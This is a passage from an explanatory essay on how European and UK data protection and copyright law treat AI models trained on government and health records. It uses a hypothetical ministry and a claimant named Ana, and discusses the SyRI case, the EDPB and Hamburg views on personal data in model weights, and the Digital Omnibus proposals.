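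Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in a 1983 case about a national census. It accepted most of the census but struck down rules that let local authorities compare the answers with their registers of residents and correct the registers, and rules that let officials pass answers to other authorities for administrative use. The judges reasoned that statistics need broad questions with no fixed use in mind, and that the state may ask such questions only if it keeps the answers away from officials who make decisions about individuals. Using the same answers for both statistics and administration undermined this separation.

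The same ruling established a right to "informational self-determination", meaning people can in principle decide who uses their personal data and for what. The court said no item of data is insignificant once computers can process it, because its importance depends on what someone can link it to. If a ministry trained a model on census answers and then used it on Ana's benefit claim, it would recreate the mixture the court rejected.

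In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software that searches and analyses data from separate police systems. Hesse was already using such software, made by the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had a law that would have allowed something similar. The police had mostly obtained the data lawfully, but the court held that analysing it together was a further intrusion because it could produce new knowledge about people, including witnesses and others who were not suspected of anything.

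Both state laws allowed such analysis to help prevent certain crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger, and placed few limits on the kinds of data and methods the police could use. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. A state can still allow this kind of analysis, but more revealing analysis requires a stronger reason. The judges added that self-learning systems could make the intrusion more serious.

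Of these cases, this one is the closest to model training because the court looked at what the police could find out, as well as where they kept the files. If a model can produce Ana's employer and her diagnosis together, a German court could treat that ability as a separate intrusion, even if both agencies had collected their records properly. But the case concerned the German constitution and the police, and benefit or health agencies have different powers.

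The Hague District Court stopped SyRI, a fraud detection system, in February 2020. Dutch law let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits, debts, housing and education. An intermediary replaced people's names with pseudonyms, linked the files and applied a risk model. It restored the identities of the people the model flagged, and a government unit decided which of them to report as worth investigating. The authorities had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods.

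The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated. The court also could not verify the government's claim that SyRI did not use self-learning methods. It therefore held that the law failed to strike the fair balance that the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The state did not appeal.

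A ministry using a language model to find fraud would have even more trouble meeting this standard. The Dutch government could have published its indicators, but even if Ana's ministry published its model's weights, it might still be unable to explain why the model flagged her. Publishing the weights might also expose the tax records.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If officials routinely stop payments when the model gives a high risk score, the ministry can't avoid these rules just by having a person click the final button.

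### Are the weights personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into fragments and keeps mathematical relationships between them, so in the authority's view the weights contain nothing that refers to a particular person the way a name or customer number does. The authority knew of attacks that extract training data but thought they could require disproportionate effort.

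On this view, merely keeping the model is not processing. Ana could ask the ministry to correct or delete an answer about her, but she would have no such rights over the weights. The ministry would have needed a legal basis for the training, but a breach at that stage would not make later use of the model unlawful.

The EDPB took a different position in December 2024. It says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that encoding information mathematically does not stop it from relating to a person. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be insignificant, taking account of all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use:

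- the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether or not the user intends to.

Authorities have to assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. But the EDPB says a model can't be anonymous if it is designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. If the ministry trained its model so that clerks could type in taxpayer numbers and get incomes, authorities could rule out anonymity without measuring how often it succeeds.

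If the ministry intended the model only for drafting letters, an authority would have to examine the evidence. Hamburg makes much the same argument about fragments as Yeong, and the experiments with invented people count against both. Hamburg's point about effort is better, since extracting one private person's details from a model trained on the web can be difficult. But the EDPB's test includes the means available to the organisation that built the model, and the ministry has Ana's taxpayer number and knows how her record was worded, so its staff could ask the model about her in a few seconds.

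The EDPB also expects the organisation to prove that its model is anonymous. An authority should accept this only if it has enough evidence that nobody can extract personal data from the model with reasonable means and that the model's answers do not relate to the people in its training data. Ana is therefore much better placed than under the US Privacy Act, which would require her to show that the model had disclosed her record.

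A tight person-level differential privacy guarantee would help the ministry much more than a low rate of copying in 50-token tests. Errors in the model's answers don't necessarily help the ministry, because the EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate. A wrong diagnosis attached to Ana's name could still count as personal data.

An answer can be personal data even when the model is anonymous. Suppose an official types in Ana's name and the gap in her pay, and a model that never saw her records answers that she may have epilepsy. The GDPR applies to both the question and the answer because they contain information about her, even though the model's weights don't.

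### A copyright case about memorised lyrics

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court considered a similar question in copyright law. It ruled for GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced substantial parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court thought the texts too long and complex for this to be chance. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies of them, even though they existed there only as probabilities. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers preparing and analysing the training data, not keeping the works in the model.

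The court's reasoning supports the EDPB's view that information can be present in weights without being stored as readable text. It also suggests that Ana could argue that permission to analyse her records doesn't include permission to retain them in another form. But the legal test is different, because copyright law protects works from being copied, while data protection law applies to information that relates to an identifiable person. Ana's income is not a work, and it is too short for the court's argument about chance to apply. How well a model memorises famous lyrics or popular books is also a poor guide to how well it memorises a private person's file.

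The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it. A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK copyright law because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. The two courts had different evidence, since in Munich GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. Even so, judges don't yet agree on how to describe what a model keeps.

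### Using a model after unlawful training

Suppose the clinic had no right to hand over its files, but the ministry has already trained the model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If the model still contains personal data and the ministry uses it, an authority has to decide in each case how far the original breach affects the later use. It would consider, among other things, whether training and using the model served separate purposes.

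If the ministry gives such a model to a separate benefits office, that office should first check whether the model was developed unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. Riskier uses require a more thorough check, so an office that decides people's benefits would have to look closely. It could hardly claim ignorance if a court had already ruled against the clinic.

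If the ministry makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data that officials type into the model.

This last rule gives an agency a reason to break the law and then remove the evidence. The ministry could take the clinic's records without permission, train a model to learn general patterns from them and keep the model. By contrast, the US and South Korean regulators described earlier ordered companies to destroy models because of how they had obtained the data, without having to show that the models still contained any.

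The ministry would find it hard to rely on the EDPB's rule, because it has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, and the unlearning methods described earlier often leave information that further training can recover. The GDPR still lets authorities act against the original training by banning processing or ordering the erasure of data, and each country decides whether they can fine public bodies. Patients whose records the clinic unlawfully shared can claim compensation for harm even if the model retains no information about them.

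### Changes under discussion in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person. Another, Article 88c, would allow organisations to use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests.

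National governments at first resisted both ideas. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they had opposed the new definition since February 2026, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments' April text explicitly rejected the AI provision. A further draft in May deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

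The governments then changed course on AI. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents them, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) an agreed position that keeps the existing definition of personal data but restores the AI provision as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The institutions then have to negotiate a common text, so none of these changes was law in early December 2026.

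People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the provision would automatically put the interests of AI companies above people's rights, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and they would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, because that legal basis requires it.

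Neither reading helps Ana's ministry much, because Article 88bis builds on legitimate interests, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. Unless the final text changes that rule, the ministry would still need a basis in law. A private company might find it easier to justify training on government records it had received, but the agency that supplied them would still have to justify handing them over.

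The Council's exception for health data wouldn't help either. Cornelißen explains that it covers only sensitive data that ends up in the training material incidentally. Developers who find such data must delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A clinic's patient file is entirely health data, and the ministry would collect it deliberately.

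The Council's proposed Article 25a on pseudonyms could matter more, because it would mean that pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. A clinic might therefore replace Ana's name with a code and argue that the ministry was receiving no personal data. But the ministry also has tax records, and it might identify her by comparing the dates of her hospital visits with the gaps in her pay. The more record systems the ministry holds, the harder it would be to claim that it can't identify people. If it passed the data to someone who could identify her, the data would be personal for that recipient.

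The package would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU law currently defines the term in its binding provisions. The definition would help determine which projects benefit from the rule that treats research as a compatible purpose. Science Europe, in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, wants the definition to depend on a project's methods, not its expected contribution to innovation. Such a test might make it harder for a ministry to call an ordinary software project research merely because the software was new.

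### The UK's rules on further use

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on further use. An organisation still weighs much the same five factors, unless its purpose is one that the act lists as compatible. Those purposes include preventing or detecting crime, assessing or collecting tax, and complying with a legal obligation, if the use is necessary for the purpose. Research with suitable safeguards also qualifies, and the act defines scientific research broadly enough to include commercial work.

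These rules would make the fraud model easier to defend in Britain than in the EU. Benefit fraud is a crime, so the ministry could argue that the new purpose is automatically compatible. But it would still have to show that it needed to train on everybody's records, which would be difficult if it could check suspicious claims with ordinary database queries.

Compatibility alone doesn't make a use lawful under the act. The ministry would still need a legal basis and a justification for using health data, and doctors' duty of confidentiality and the secrecy rules for tax records would still apply. The act also wouldn't have settled the dispute over Foresight, because NHS England held the GP data under a direction with its own limits.

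The ICO has promised to publish more detailed guidance on purpose limitation, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. In May 2026, the ICO said it was also developing a code of practice on AI. The 2025 act replaces the single commissioner with a board-run Information Commission, as Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* explains.

In October 2026 the ICO reported on two years of work with leading AI developers. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The changes included clearer information about how the companies use people's data and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The regulator had paused its work with an eleventh company, xAI, after opening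 a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot.

The report also addresses whether a model can contain personal data. The ICO had already said in 2024 that generative models may embed training data in a form that people can retrieve, which is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) acknowledged that current ways of training models "present technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law, in a passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The ICO is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. That could lead to better technical methods, looser rules, or both.

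Some of the companies' difficulties come from collecting so much text that they can't know whose data it contains. A ministry that trains on tax and clinic files has a list of everyone in them. Before training, it can write to those people, as *Bara* suggests it should, and leave out anyone who successfully objects. After training, it has the same trouble as the companies in correcting or deleting what the model has learned.
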